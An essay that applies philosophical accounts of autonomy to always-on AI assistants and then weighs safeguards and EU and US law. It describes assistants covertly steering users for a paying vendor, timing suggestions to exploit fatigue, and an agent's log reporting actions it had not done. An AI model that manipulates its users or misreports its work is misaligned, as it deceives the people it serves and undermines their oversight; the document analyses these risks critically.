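The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in 1971. He pointed out that people have desires about their desires, and argued that they govern themselves when they endorse the motives they act on. One smoker may give in to a craving that he wishes did not move him, while another is happy to act on the same craving. On Frankfurt's account, only the first fails to govern himself, even if neither could resist. Frankfurt later described this endorsement as satisfaction, an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards the motive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*.

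A designer who works down her assistant's list every morning and feels no urge to work differently passes this test. She would pass even if the vendor had spent two years coaxing her into working this way, because the test does not depend on how she came to endorse it. Critics think the origin of her endorsement should matter, because someone who can manipulate a person's desires can also manipulate her opinion of them. A third level of desires to check the second would also need checking.

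Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, therefore added a condition he called procedural independence, which requires that other people have not distorted a person's reflection through manipulation or deception. John Christman later made the history of a motive part of the test. Roughly, a motive is a person's own if she would not have resisted it if she had watched it form. Suppose the designer learns that she came to prefer logos because her assistant always put logo enquiries first. By Christman's test, the preference is hers if the discovery doesn't bother her, but not if it appals her. Both accounts are history-based, since the answer depends on how she came to think as she does.

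In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy depends on a person's situation as well as her mind. He required the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. One of his examples is a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but he is not autonomous because none of these choices matters much. A worker who approves forty small actions a day could be in a similar, if more comfortable, position if she no longer gets to make the larger decisions.

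Relational accounts start from the fact that people learn to govern themselves, and can lose that ability, through their dealings with others. Some say that an autonomous person must have enough self-respect and self-trust to form her own point of view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). Others hold that nobody under another person's command is autonomous, even if they accepted it willingly. Andrea Westlund proposes a milder requirement, that an autonomous person is ready to answer for her choices when asked for her reasons.

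Excessive deference to other people's wishes is one of the "hard cases" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. Philosophers have different intuitions about such cases. Khader (2020) points out that a woman who has reflected and still believes that wives should be submissive seems autonomous to some philosophers, while others think that any theory that implies she is autonomous must be wrong.

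Psychologists use the word "autonomy" differently from philosophers. In self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s, autonomy is a need to feel that one is acting willingly. Researchers measure it with questionnaires about whether people feel free to choose what they do or pressured into it. Someone who gladly follows another person's suggestion can score highly. The autonomy ratings in workplace experiments, such as Ghosh and colleagues' study of an AI in a meeting, are closer to this idea than to the philosophers' accounts.

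The feeling can differ from the facts. People in Yang's investment experiment felt no extra pressure when the AI altered their letter.

### Four cases

A designer might have a human secretary who is perfect at the job. The secretary knows the designer's clients, notices the missing invoice, and brings her the right problem at the right time. The designer endorses the arrangement, has more time for other options, keeps her authority and feels no pressure. She has lost no autonomy on any of these accounts, so handing over the initiative is not in itself a loss of autonomy.

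*The Intercepted Self (2025)* considers the same comparison, but warns that AI models may be able to analyse their users' preferences and change those preferences to reach an objective. A human secretary can do some of this too. Suppose an accounting-software company secretly pays half the wages of the designer's secretary, who mentions its products whenever the designer is tired. The designer is as content as before but has lost some autonomy on Raz's account, and probably on the history-based ones. The cause is the assistant's secret loyalty to someone else, which a human assistant can have as well as an AI one.

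Software could make the problem much larger, because its maker can learn from millions of users what persuades people, while a secretary learns only what persuades one employer. According to a November 2023 forecast collected by the American research centre Imagining the Digital Future, every conversation with a digital assistant can teach its maker which words, tones and timings are persuasive.

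In the second case, the assistant always correctly predicts what the designer would have chosen. It sends the emails she would have sent and takes the jobs she would have taken, so her business turns out exactly as it would have without the assistant. If autonomy meant only getting what one would have chosen, she would not have lost any.

The designer has lost the chance to do some of her work herself, though this may not be a loss of autonomy. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher imagines telling his partner he has done the vacuuming when a robot did it. He chose to buy the robot, but he is not entitled to the pride of someone who cleaned the floor. Wheeler and colleagues found that people's views on delegation reflected the value of taking part in an activity, as well as trust and financial benefit. The designer may want to write to a favourite client herself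 even if the assistant would send the same words.

The prediction also gives her the result of a decision she has not made herself. If she had compared the packaging enquiries, she might have discovered what she wants from packaging. Some preferences form only when a person thinks about the choice, so a perfect predictor would have to reproduce her thinking. This is a loss of autonomy if autonomy requires her to use her own reasoning, but not if it requires only that her work follow her values, because a perfect predictor would change course as soon as she tired of logos.

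Existing software is far less capable than this. Lai and colleagues could not reliably predict even which emails people would want AI to draft. The preference loop can also leave an assistant proposing logos long after the designer has changed her mind.

In the third case, the designer receives two identical messages in February saying that the museum competition closes in March. One is a reminder she set herself in January. It carries out a decision she had already made, and some philosophers think that people govern themselves over time largely through such plans. The assistant sent the other because it guessed, from the web pages she had been reading, that she would want it.

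On Frankfurt's account, the difference does not matter if she endorses acting on the message. On a history-based account, the inferred reminder is also acceptable, as long as she would accept its origin. She would probably not mind a reminder sent because she had opened the competition's page three times, but she might mind one sent because people who enter competitions tend to buy the vendor's premium plan.

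A reminder she set herself may no longer fit her goals if, for example, she set it two years ago for a career she no longer wants. She could also give the assistant a rule, such as flagging every job still unbilled after a week. *Self++ (2026)*, a framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, argues that this kind of delegation preserves autonomy because the software extends a policy the user has chosen. She does not foresee each message, but she has decided what kind to expect. But her rule about unbilled jobs does not cover suggestions about which clients to drop.

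In the fourth case, the designer has used the assistant for two years and is content. When a friend asks why she never does packaging, she can only say that logos are what comes up. She is autonomous on Frankfurt's later account, since she feels no inner resistance, and she would score well on a questionnaire. But she fails Westlund's test because she cannot answer for her choice.

The designer may also fail Raz's condition about mental abilities, which Danaher interprets as requiring a rationale the person can understand. Danaher argues that someone who follows a recommendation they don't understand can still understand why they trust it. The serious problem begins when this deference becomes automatic, as hers may have.

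The designer's inability to explain herself is weak evidence that she has lost autonomy. Good designers often choose a colour by eye without being able to say why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that acting on a whim can express a person's deepest commitments better than acting after critical reflection. The designer's response to a reason would be more revealing. Her friend could mention that packaging pays twice as much and that the designer used to love it. If she thinks this over and decides either way, she still governs her work. If she agrees with every word and then starts on the next morning's list as usual, her friend has more cause for concern.

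### The argument from opting in

Defenders of always-on assistants can reply that the designer asked for all this. Their argument runs as follows.

1. The designer chose the assistant.
2. She can switch it off.
3. She is satisfied with it.
4. An arrangement respects a person's autonomy if she chose it, can leave it and is satisfied with it.
5. Therefore, the assistant respects her autonomy.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from objections to paternalism, the practice of interfering with people against their will for their own good. A critic who tells a contented adult that she is not really autonomous may be preparing to overrule her choices.

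The first premise is weaker than it looks, because she chose the assistant before it had affected her. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, raises a similar problem about people's consent to sharing personal data. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. Companies also ask for consent to future uses nobody has thought of yet, and the harm often builds up over many transactions that each look harmless.

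Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, describe the same kind of build-up in chatbots that talk to people in a caring way. Each reply can be appropriate while the overall pattern does harm, for example when decisions gradually pass from the user to the system. The designer can approve every step without ever approving the overall result.

But people often consent to things that will change them in ways they cannot foresee. A student who moves abroad for university may come home with different friends, tastes and ambitions, but the choice to go was still the student's own. The objection therefore holds only if the designer had no fair chance to learn what sort of effects to expect. A new student can ask older students, but the designer has almost nobody to ask, because Muse, Dots and Duet have been available to the public for less than three months. Many employees did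 not choose to use an assistant in the first place, because their companies chose it for them.

The second premise, that people can stop using an assistant, is literally true, but stopping can become hard. Imagining the Digital Future forecast that people would always be able to turn their assistants off and that few would want to. Defenders can answer that people are reluctant to give up anything useful, and that relying on a dishwasher doesn't make anyone less autonomous. Some figures help to distinguish this reluctance from a loss of autonomy.

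Suppose a month's work is worth 100 units to a designer before she gets the assistant and 120 with it. After two years, a month without it is worth only 85, because she is out of practice. If she stopped using it then, she would lose 35 units a month. Of these, 20 are the ordinary benefit of a good tool, and the other 15 are due to the practice she missed while using it.

Suppose the vendor raises its price and adds adverts until a month with the assistant is worth only 90 to her. She will sensibly stay, since 90 is better than 85, but she would have had 100 if she had never started. Her decision to stay is therefore not evidence that the arrangement has been good for her.

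The third premise is that she is satisfied, but the assistant may have helped to produce that satisfaction. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people, without noticing, adjust what they want to what they can get. The designer wanted packaging work and may have stopped wanting it because she saw little of it. The preference loop could have this effect, and the experiments with biased writing suggestions show that unrequested help can shift people's opinions without most of them realising.

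People also come to like things through experience, so a changed preference is not always suspect. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster suggested a way to tell the difference. An adaptive preference should reverse when the missing options return, while one that comes from experience should last. The designer's preference for logos was adaptive if her old enthusiasm for packaging comes back when she receives four good packaging enquiries, but it came from experience if she considers them properly and still prefers logos.

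The fourth premise is philosophical. Relational accounts that deny autonomy to anyone under another's command reject it, because a person can freely choose a life in which someone else makes her decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a drawback of this view: only people who live in ways the theorist finds acceptable can count as autonomous. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience, for example, would not count, and she might reasonably disagree. In any event, the designer's case is much milder, because her assistant cannot give her orders.

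The conclusion is also narrower than defenders need, because respecting someone's autonomy is different from preserving it. People respect an adult friend's decision to smoke, even though the friend may later be unable to stop. The argument from opting in is a good reason not to take the assistant away from the designer, at least while its premises remain true, but it does not show that she has lost no autonomy.

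### Danaher's qualified defence

Danaher (2018) thinks that AI assistants pose some risks to autonomy but no unusual threat. They can even help meet Raz's requirement that people have adequate options. People have more books, films and services to choose from than they could compare, and an assistant can narrow these down to a manageable number that suits them. Danaher acknowledges that the evidence is mixed on whether too much choice paralyses people. The designer would also gain little from a filter that cut ten enquiries to four if it removed all the packaging jobs.

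Assistants may also help people who have too much on their minds. Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir in which people who were short of money did worse on tests of reasoning and self-control, apparently because the shortage absorbed their attention. If the designer is behind on her rent, an assistant that keeps track of who owes her money might let her think more clearly about her career, which would be a gain in autonomy on almost any account of the term.

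Danaher's main concern is independence, because companies design assistants for profit and could steer people towards choices that suit them. He suggests weighing this risk against the number of options a person has. People should probably avoid an assistant if the options are few and they find its maker's motives abhorrent. They have little to fear if there are too many options to compare and the maker's motives are acceptable, but other combinations require judgement.

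He also warns against "a narrative of helplessness". People can ignore an assistant or stop using it, and no one can judge better than they can whether a choice has made them happy.

This advice suits the assistants of 2018 better than those of 2026. Danaher assumed that an assistant mostly makes recommendations and that people choose whether to act on them. An always-on assistant may finish a draft before its user knows there is a choice, which leaves no obvious moment to weigh the options or consider the maker's motives. Even if the designer is the best judge of whether she is happy with her work, she may not be a good judge of what led her to want it.

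### Yeung on hypernudging

A nudge is a way of presenting options that makes people more likely to choose one without ruling out the rest, such as putting the fruit in front of the cake in a cafeteria. Yeung uses the word "hypernudge" for software that does this continuously and adjusts to each person. For example, a navigation app suggests a new route whenever the driver ignores the last one, unlike a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances.

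A hypernudge can draw on what the person does next and on trends across the whole population, and it sends data back to the company for other uses. Suppose that on Monday the designer ignores a suggestion to change her invoicing service. The assistant could repeat it on Thursday in different words, at an hour when designers like her tend to agree. She could still refuse each time. Nobody has shown that Muse, Dots or Duet works this way, but each has the regular contact with its users that hypernudging requires.

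Yeung argues that consent to data collection is not consent to deception. A cafeteria could put up a sign saying it has moved the healthy food forward so that more people will choose it. Customers could then accept the nudge or eat elsewhere, but Yeung expects the sign to make the nudge less effective. Yeung may be too optimistic about disclosure, since labels and warnings had little effect in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books.

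Danaher replies that a hypernudge differs from an ordinary nudge only in degree, and that personalisation often serves what the user already wants. He argues that the power of a few technology companies has a precedent, since the Church once greatly influenced the choices open to ordinary Europeans. He adds that the public can more easily hold a few well-known companies to account, as it did after Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target voters.

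Personalisation makes it harder for people to compare what they have been told, which the comparison with the Church overlooks. Members of a congregation heard the same sermon and could argue about it afterwards. Two designers who get different briefings from their assistants cannot easily discover that both assistants are promoting the same invoicing service, each with the argument most likely to persuade its user. The public learned about Cambridge Analytica partly because a former insider spoke out, but insiders cannot be relied on to do so.

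Yeung and Danaher both recognise that people's surroundings shape what they want. Yeung concludes that individual consent is too weak a basis for judging technologies that shape people, while Danaher concludes that AI assistants are not a special case. Their shared observation cannot settle this disagreement without a way to tell acceptable influence from influence that undermines autonomy.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

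In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who persuades the designer offers her reasons or incentives, and someone who coerces her leaves her no acceptable alternative, but in both cases she knows what is happening. A manipulator influences her decision without her awareness, typically by exploiting a weakness such as tiredness or guilt, and this is still manipulation if the result is good for her. Even if she loses money, Susser and colleagues consider the damage to her autonomy the deeper harm, because she has acted on someone else's reasons while believing they were her own.

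An influence on the designer can be open even if she does not understand the psychology behind it. People manage well with rough assumptions about why they are being shown something. The designer assumes her briefing starts with whatever matters most to her. If a payment from an accounting company determines the order, her assumption is false and the influence is hidden.

The assistant could recommend an invoicing service to the designer in three ways. In the first, the vendor labels the recommendation as an advert. In the second, the vendor conceals that it earns a commission and times the message for late afternoon, when she tends to say yes. In the third, nobody has paid anything, and the software recommends the service because she once clicked on it. Only the second is manipulation on this view, because someone has to intend the hidden influence, though the third could change her habits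 just as much.

Some philosophers think manipulation can happen in the open. On one such view, manipulation is careless influence, which means trying to change what people do without caring whether they have good reasons to change. A company that trained its assistant to get as many suggestions accepted as possible, and never asked whether users had reason to accept them, would fit this description even if it published its method. In one respect, this view suits always-on assistants better than a view that requires manipulation to be hidden, since much of the worry is about effects that nobody plans or checks for.

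### Which effects are losses

The table shows whether five possible effects on the designer count as a loss of autonomy.

| Effect | Frankfurt | History-based | Raz | Relational | Felt volition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hands over chores, and loses skills she is glad to lose | No | No | No | No | No |
| A vendor secretly steers her in a way she would reject, but she is content | No | Yes | Yes | On most versions | No |
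| Her tastes drift because the software repeats her past choices | No | If she would object | If she loses good options | Disputed | No |
| She is content but cannot say why she works as she does | No | Depends on how it happened | If she defers automatically | On Westlund's version | No |
| She rejects the priorities she works to but has no workable way out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many complaints are about the first effect. The calculator objection is correct that a person can forget how to do a chore without becoming less autonomous, provided she does not need the skill to check the work or to stop using the assistant. Over-reliance, such as sending a wrong invoice without reading it, is usually a mistake rather than a loss of autonomy.

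Cases where people approve something different from what they asked for are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that people who misunderstand what they are doing have, in a sense, not authorised it. This view fits the participants who wanted to cancel an investment but sent a letter that only suspended it. Yang likewise argues that a person's keeping the final choice does not by itself establish their control over the action.

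All the accounts of autonomy would find a loss only if a worker both disagrees with the priorities she works under and cannot easily leave. An agency designer who gets 100 emails a day, for example, might want to write the delicate ones herself but be unable to keep up if she does, and have no other job to go to. She would not endorse how she works, would have no good alternative, would answer to someone else's priorities and would feel the pressure. If she agreed with the priorities or could easily leave, at least one account would find no loss. No published study has documented a worker in this position because of an always-on assistant.

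Most of the worry concerns the three effects in between, where the user is content. Someone who accepts Frankfurt's account can dismiss all three, but must also accept that the secretly paid secretary took no autonomy from her employer, which is hard to believe. The history-based accounts handle the four cases better, because they imply that the secretly paid secretary reduced her employer's autonomy but that the honest secretary and the reminder the designer set did not reduce anyone's. On these accounts, the same drift towards logos can also be a loss for one designer and harmless for another.

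Accounts of autonomy that depend on how a person would react to the full history of a preference are hard to apply, because nobody can easily check that reaction. Salvi and colleagues came close when they told people that the books they had chosen were sponsored. Few changed their minds. People might object more if they learned that an assistant had steered them into a line of work.

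## Safeguards and how well they work

A safeguard that works against one effect may be useless against another. For example, an approval step can stop the designer's assistant from sending a client the wrong invoice, but it does nothing to keep her in practice at writing invoices, and little to make her ask whether she should bill this client at all. Researchers have also tested some safeguards far more than others.

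| Safeguard | Effect it targets | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Level of initiative set by type of task | Losing the habit of noticing and starting | None |
| Help held back until a natural break | Interruption and annoyance | Five days with a coding assistant |
| Approval steps | Actions the user does not want | Dangerous commands planted among a coding agent's requests |
| Readable activity log | Mistakes nobody notices | Three studies of a web agent, with 12 people each |
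| Questions people must answer first | Over-reliance | An experiment with 214 people |
| Critiques attached to suggestions | Settling a question too early | An experiment with 24 people |
| Regular work without AI | Dependence | Studies of airline pilots |

Only the coding assistant in the second row came close to being always on. The other tests used AI that people had asked for help, or older automation.

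### What Dots and Duet provide

OpenAI's dots can look through connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but this background research is read-only, according to Southern's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026). A dot could therefore find overnight that an invoice is missing, but could not send one. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can also set Custom Rules about the actions a dot may take, and a separate check takes place before it acts.

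Users must also approve purchases made through ChatGPT's Wallet, which Ortiz says OpenAI has opened to Plus subscribers in the US. OpenAI added an Activity view at the same time, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI brings dots to ChatGPT Plus and expands in Europe* (2026). Duet also has an approval step.

Controls such as read-only access mostly prevent unauthorised actions. If a phishing email fools a read-only assistant at three in the morning, the assistant cannot immediately send a payment. But it can still influence which of ten enquiries a designer hears about first.

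The separate automated check has a similar limit. Its accuracy does not drop after fifty requests, unlike that of the paid testers of Anthropic's coding agent, who grew careless. It could catch an email that breaks one of the designer's rules, but not an invoice that is wrong only because of something said on a phone call.

The controls also have to cover more actions as the assistants gain more access. Ortiz reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a test of whether its controls help users stay attentive or keep up their skills.

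### Choosing when the assistant steps in

An assistant could let people choose how much initiative it takes on each type of task. The designer might want it to send routine invoices by itself, mention deadlines without acting on them, and say nothing about logos. This fits the evidence that people want to keep some tasks and are happy to give up others. She could also use the settings to protect particular skills. The chess students lost most when they got answers to problems they could have solved, so she might let the assistant point out that a price needs negotiating but not draft the offer.

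Nobody appears to have tested whether such settings preserve skills. One difficulty is that people have to predict which help they will want, and Lai and colleagues found that people misjudge their own reasons for wanting it. But the chess students knew they were pressing the button too often and then pressed it more, so a limit chosen in advance may work better than relying on self-restraint in the moment.

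OpenAI presents its Custom Rules as rules for taking action, which addresses only part of the problem of over-reliance and loss of autonomy. For example, a rule against emailing clients does not stop a dot from suggesting what to tell them.

People welcome help more when an assistant holds it until a natural break. Developers using ProAIDE, for example, opened more suggestions after finishing a piece of work. There is also evidence from a two-week field experiment on phone notifications, published in 2019. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues found that people who received their notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive and less stressed than people who received them as usual. People who got no notifications benefited little and became more anxious about missing something.

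Well-timed reminders are less annoying, but deliberately delaying them would do more to reduce dependence. If the assistant waited until Monday to mention a missing invoice, the designer would have the weekend to remember it herself. If she forgot 50 bills over several years, as in the earlier example, at worst 50 payments would arrive three days late. She might accept that to stay in the habit of checking.

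### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that requires people to think before they can continue. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them on 199 people who were choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked to ask. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

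One of the three steps was having to ask for help. An always-on assistant removes that step by design, so its maker would have to give users another reason to stop and think.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Microsoft Research, tested two forcing functions on plans written by an AI. They asked 214 people to review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including analysing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated. After a first look, each person had to do one of four things.

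| Group | Required step | People |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Click "Proceed" | 60 |
| Assumptions | Choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed | 45 |
| What if | Choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed | 50 |
| Both | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question | 59 |

Participants then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted mistake. Over-reliance was lowest among people who got the assumptions question and highest among those who got the what-if question. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small, equivalent to a correlation of 0.19.

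Neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues call the assumptions question the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but they found only that it did better than the what-if question.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranked the assumptions group last for accuracy instead of first, with less than half the no-prompt group's odds of accurate feedback. The paper describes the two rankings as consistent, although one is the exact reverse of the other. The tasks with planted mistakes also change from harder to easier in the adjusted analysis. The statistical model may have been predicting wrong answers instead of right ones, which would explain the reversals and mean that the assumptions question helped. It is therefore unclear whether the question is better than no question.

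The prompts did change how people worked. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both question prompts and a version with no prompt. The questions led many of them to go back to the source documents, including some who had barely looked at them before. Six preferred the assumptions question, and only one preferred no prompt.

However, people's opinions were a poor guide to which prompts worked. Participants in the main experiment rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but answering both did not make their feedback significantly more accurate. In interviews, one person said the what-if question interrupted their thinking, and another called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful".

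An assumptions question seems well suited to the designer's invoice. If she had to confirm that the client wants a separate bill for each job, she would probably remember the phone call. But the participants in the experiment saw only five prompts and, unlike the designer, could earn a bonus for good feedback. By her fiftieth invoice, she might confirm the assumption as automatically as she now presses "send".

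### Critiques beside suggestions

A provocation is a short critique that appears next to an AI suggestion. It is easier to ignore than a forcing function, because people can carry on without answering it. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested provocations on shortlisting, which means choosing a few items from a long list, such as job applicants to interview.

Twenty-four people used a spreadsheet tool in which an AI suggested criteria, weighted them and ranked the items. One group saw only the criteria, while the other also saw up to two sentences about each criterion's risks, biases or limitations, or about an alternative.

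Drosos and colleagues found that the critiques could get people to think critically about the suggestions and their own reasoning. How people experienced the critiques depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, how responsible they felt for the result, and whether they could do anything about the problems raised. Software designers can easily overlook this last condition, but a warning that a criterion may be biased is of little use to someone who has no other criterion to use.

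The study was mainly about people's experience, and 24 participants are too few to show reliably how much the shortlists improved. But it does address an effect that most safeguards miss, which is that an error-free suggestion can still keep someone from considering a better option. For example, a note beside the drafted reply to the restaurant owner could have prompted the designer to consider whether she wanted to keep him as a client.

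The same AI would probably write both the reply and the critique, so it would also influence which doubts she considers. She might then feel she had looked at the matter from all sides. Drosos and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot helped scientists think about the risks of their work but could also make them believe they had been more thorough than they were.

Such prompts might have a lasting effect. The provocations draw on earlier work by Gavriel Salomon, in which software asked students questions while they read. Their reading comprehension improved, and the improvement lasted. If critiques taught the designer to ask the same questions unprompted, they would protect her deliberation even when the assistant was off. Drosos and colleagues did not set out to test this.

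### Reading the log

An activity log lists what an assistant did, so people can check its work later instead of watching it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested how well this works for a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. The agent already had several of the usual safeguards, which let people edit its plan, take over the browser and approve any action it could not undo.

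In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once. The employees and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two.

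Participants found the logs long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back over the agent's work if they had not checked it immediately. This is a serious problem for an assistant that works overnight, because its user can only check the work later.

In the second study, another 12 people judged finished tasks using three kinds of shorter summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a specification of the task. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable.

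Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on a third group of 12. People found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 of a standard deviation. These estimates are rough because the group was so small, but they suggest that a clear log can reassure people without making them better at catching mistakes.

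The forcing function made people work out the agent's assumptions, which the new interface displayed for them. That extra effort may be important, but nobody has compared the two directly.

Logs are also poor at showing what the assistant didn't do. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it had not scrolled down to a section of the page, and a list of its actions does not show where it failed to look. Likewise, the designer could read her assistant's entire activity log without learning that it had overlooked the museum competition.

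### Practising without the assistant

Regular work without AI is the most direct safeguard against dependence. Aviation has long experience with a similar safeguard. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration was concerned that pilots relied too much on automation and encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often.

A study from the following year suggests that people should practise the thinking that automation normally does for them. Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away various kinds of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even though many seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it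 cannot show how much skill these pilots had lost.

If office work is similar, the designer will remember how to write an invoice long after she has stopped noticing that one is missing, so writing a few by hand would exercise the wrong skill. It would be more useful for her to list what needs doing each morning before she opens the briefing, then compare her list with it. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would take only a few minutes and would also show her what the briefing tends to leave out.

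Longer breaks from the assistant lose more of the time it saves. If it saves the designer 100 hours a year, working without it one week in ten loses her about ten of them. That may be too much time to spend maintaining her skill at laying out invoices, but reasonable for maintaining her sense of which clients are in trouble. An employee whose workload has grown to match the assistant's speed would also need her manager to reduce it for that week.

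### Friction and the off switch

Most of these safeguards work by slowing people down, so they have to be worth the time. Suppose the designer must answer a 30-second question about each of 100 drafts, ten of which are wrong. The questions take 50 minutes in total. If they help her catch five errors instead of two, and each error would have taken 30 minutes to fix, she avoids 90 minutes of work, for a net saving of 40 minutes.

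If the question appeared with only 20 drafts, answering it would take ten minutes in total, and catching one more error would more than make up for that time. But the assistant would have to pick the right 20. It could pick the drafts it rates least likely to be correct, though it may give a high rating to an invoice even when a phone call has made it wrong. Picking the largest invoices might work better, because mistakes in those would be the most expensive.

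People can also turn off a safeguard that annoys them. If a question halves over-reliance among those who keep it, but 70% of users turn it off, over-reliance falls by only 15% overall. The reduction could be even smaller, because the people who keep the question may already be careful. The experiments on forcing functions did not measure how often people would turn such questions off, since participants had to answer them to finish the study.

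Vendors have little reason to require a question that takes users 30 seconds to answer. Users notice the delay but may never learn of the error the question prevented, so a rival product without it will seem better. An employer could prevent users from turning the question off, but couldn't ensure that they do more than click through it. Safeguards that require no effort from users, such as read-only research, are much easier to keep in place, but they do the least to reduce dependence or encourage deliberation.

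### What the law covers

European law has just become more relevant, because Dots reached Europe on 2 December, TestingCatalog reports. Duet's preview opened only in the US.

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The impairment must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

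The last condition, significant harm, excludes many cases. If a vendor secretly took a commission to recommend an invoicing service, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation even if the service was good, but a few wasted euros a month would probably not amount to significant harm under the Act. EU consumer law prohibits hidden advertising, but it protects consumers, and the designer is buying for her business. Neither law covers a slow drift towards logo work that involves no deception.

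The Act also requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias, override its output and stop it. This requirement sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Awareness alone may not help much, since warnings about bias had little effect in the experiments with opinionated writing assistants and sponsored books.

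This duty applies only to uses the Act classifies as high-risk. At work, these include hiring, promoting and dismissing staff, monitoring and evaluating them, and allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A system that watched an agency's junior designers and assigned their jobs accordingly would probably count, but the freelance designer's assistant, which drafts her invoices and sorts her email, would not. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

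The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more assistants, though it protects personal data, not skills or habits of thought. It exempts purely personal or household activities, such as using an assistant to plan a holiday, but the company that processes the data must still comply. A freelancer in the EU who uses an assistant for her business is not exempt, so she needs a lawful basis for letting it process her clients' messages and must tell them how she uses their data.

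The GDPR also gives people a right to take their data to another company, but this only partly solves the problem of leaving an assistant. Guidance that European regulators issued in 2017 limits the right to data a person has provided, including records of their activity, and excludes what a company has inferred from those records. The designer could take her message history to a rival, but the vendor could keep the assistant's conclusion that she usually bills within two days, and the rival would have to work that out again.

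Employers in the EU need a lawful basis for monitoring staff and may collect only the data their stated purpose requires. Regulators seldom accept employees' consent as that basis, because people find it hard to refuse their boss. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, set related standards in 2017. A Romanian company had dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu after reading his private messages on a work account. The court found a breach of his right to privacy, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether his employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring.

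New York State requires much less of employers. Since May 2022, private employers that monitor their staff's email, phone calls or internet use must tell new employees in writing, get them to acknowledge it, and post a notice where staff can see it. Fines start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for a third violation. The law would probably apply to an agency that read its employees' messages through their assistants, but it doesn't give those employees a right to refuse. Nor does it protect a freelance designer who bought the assistant herself, because she has no employer to notify her.
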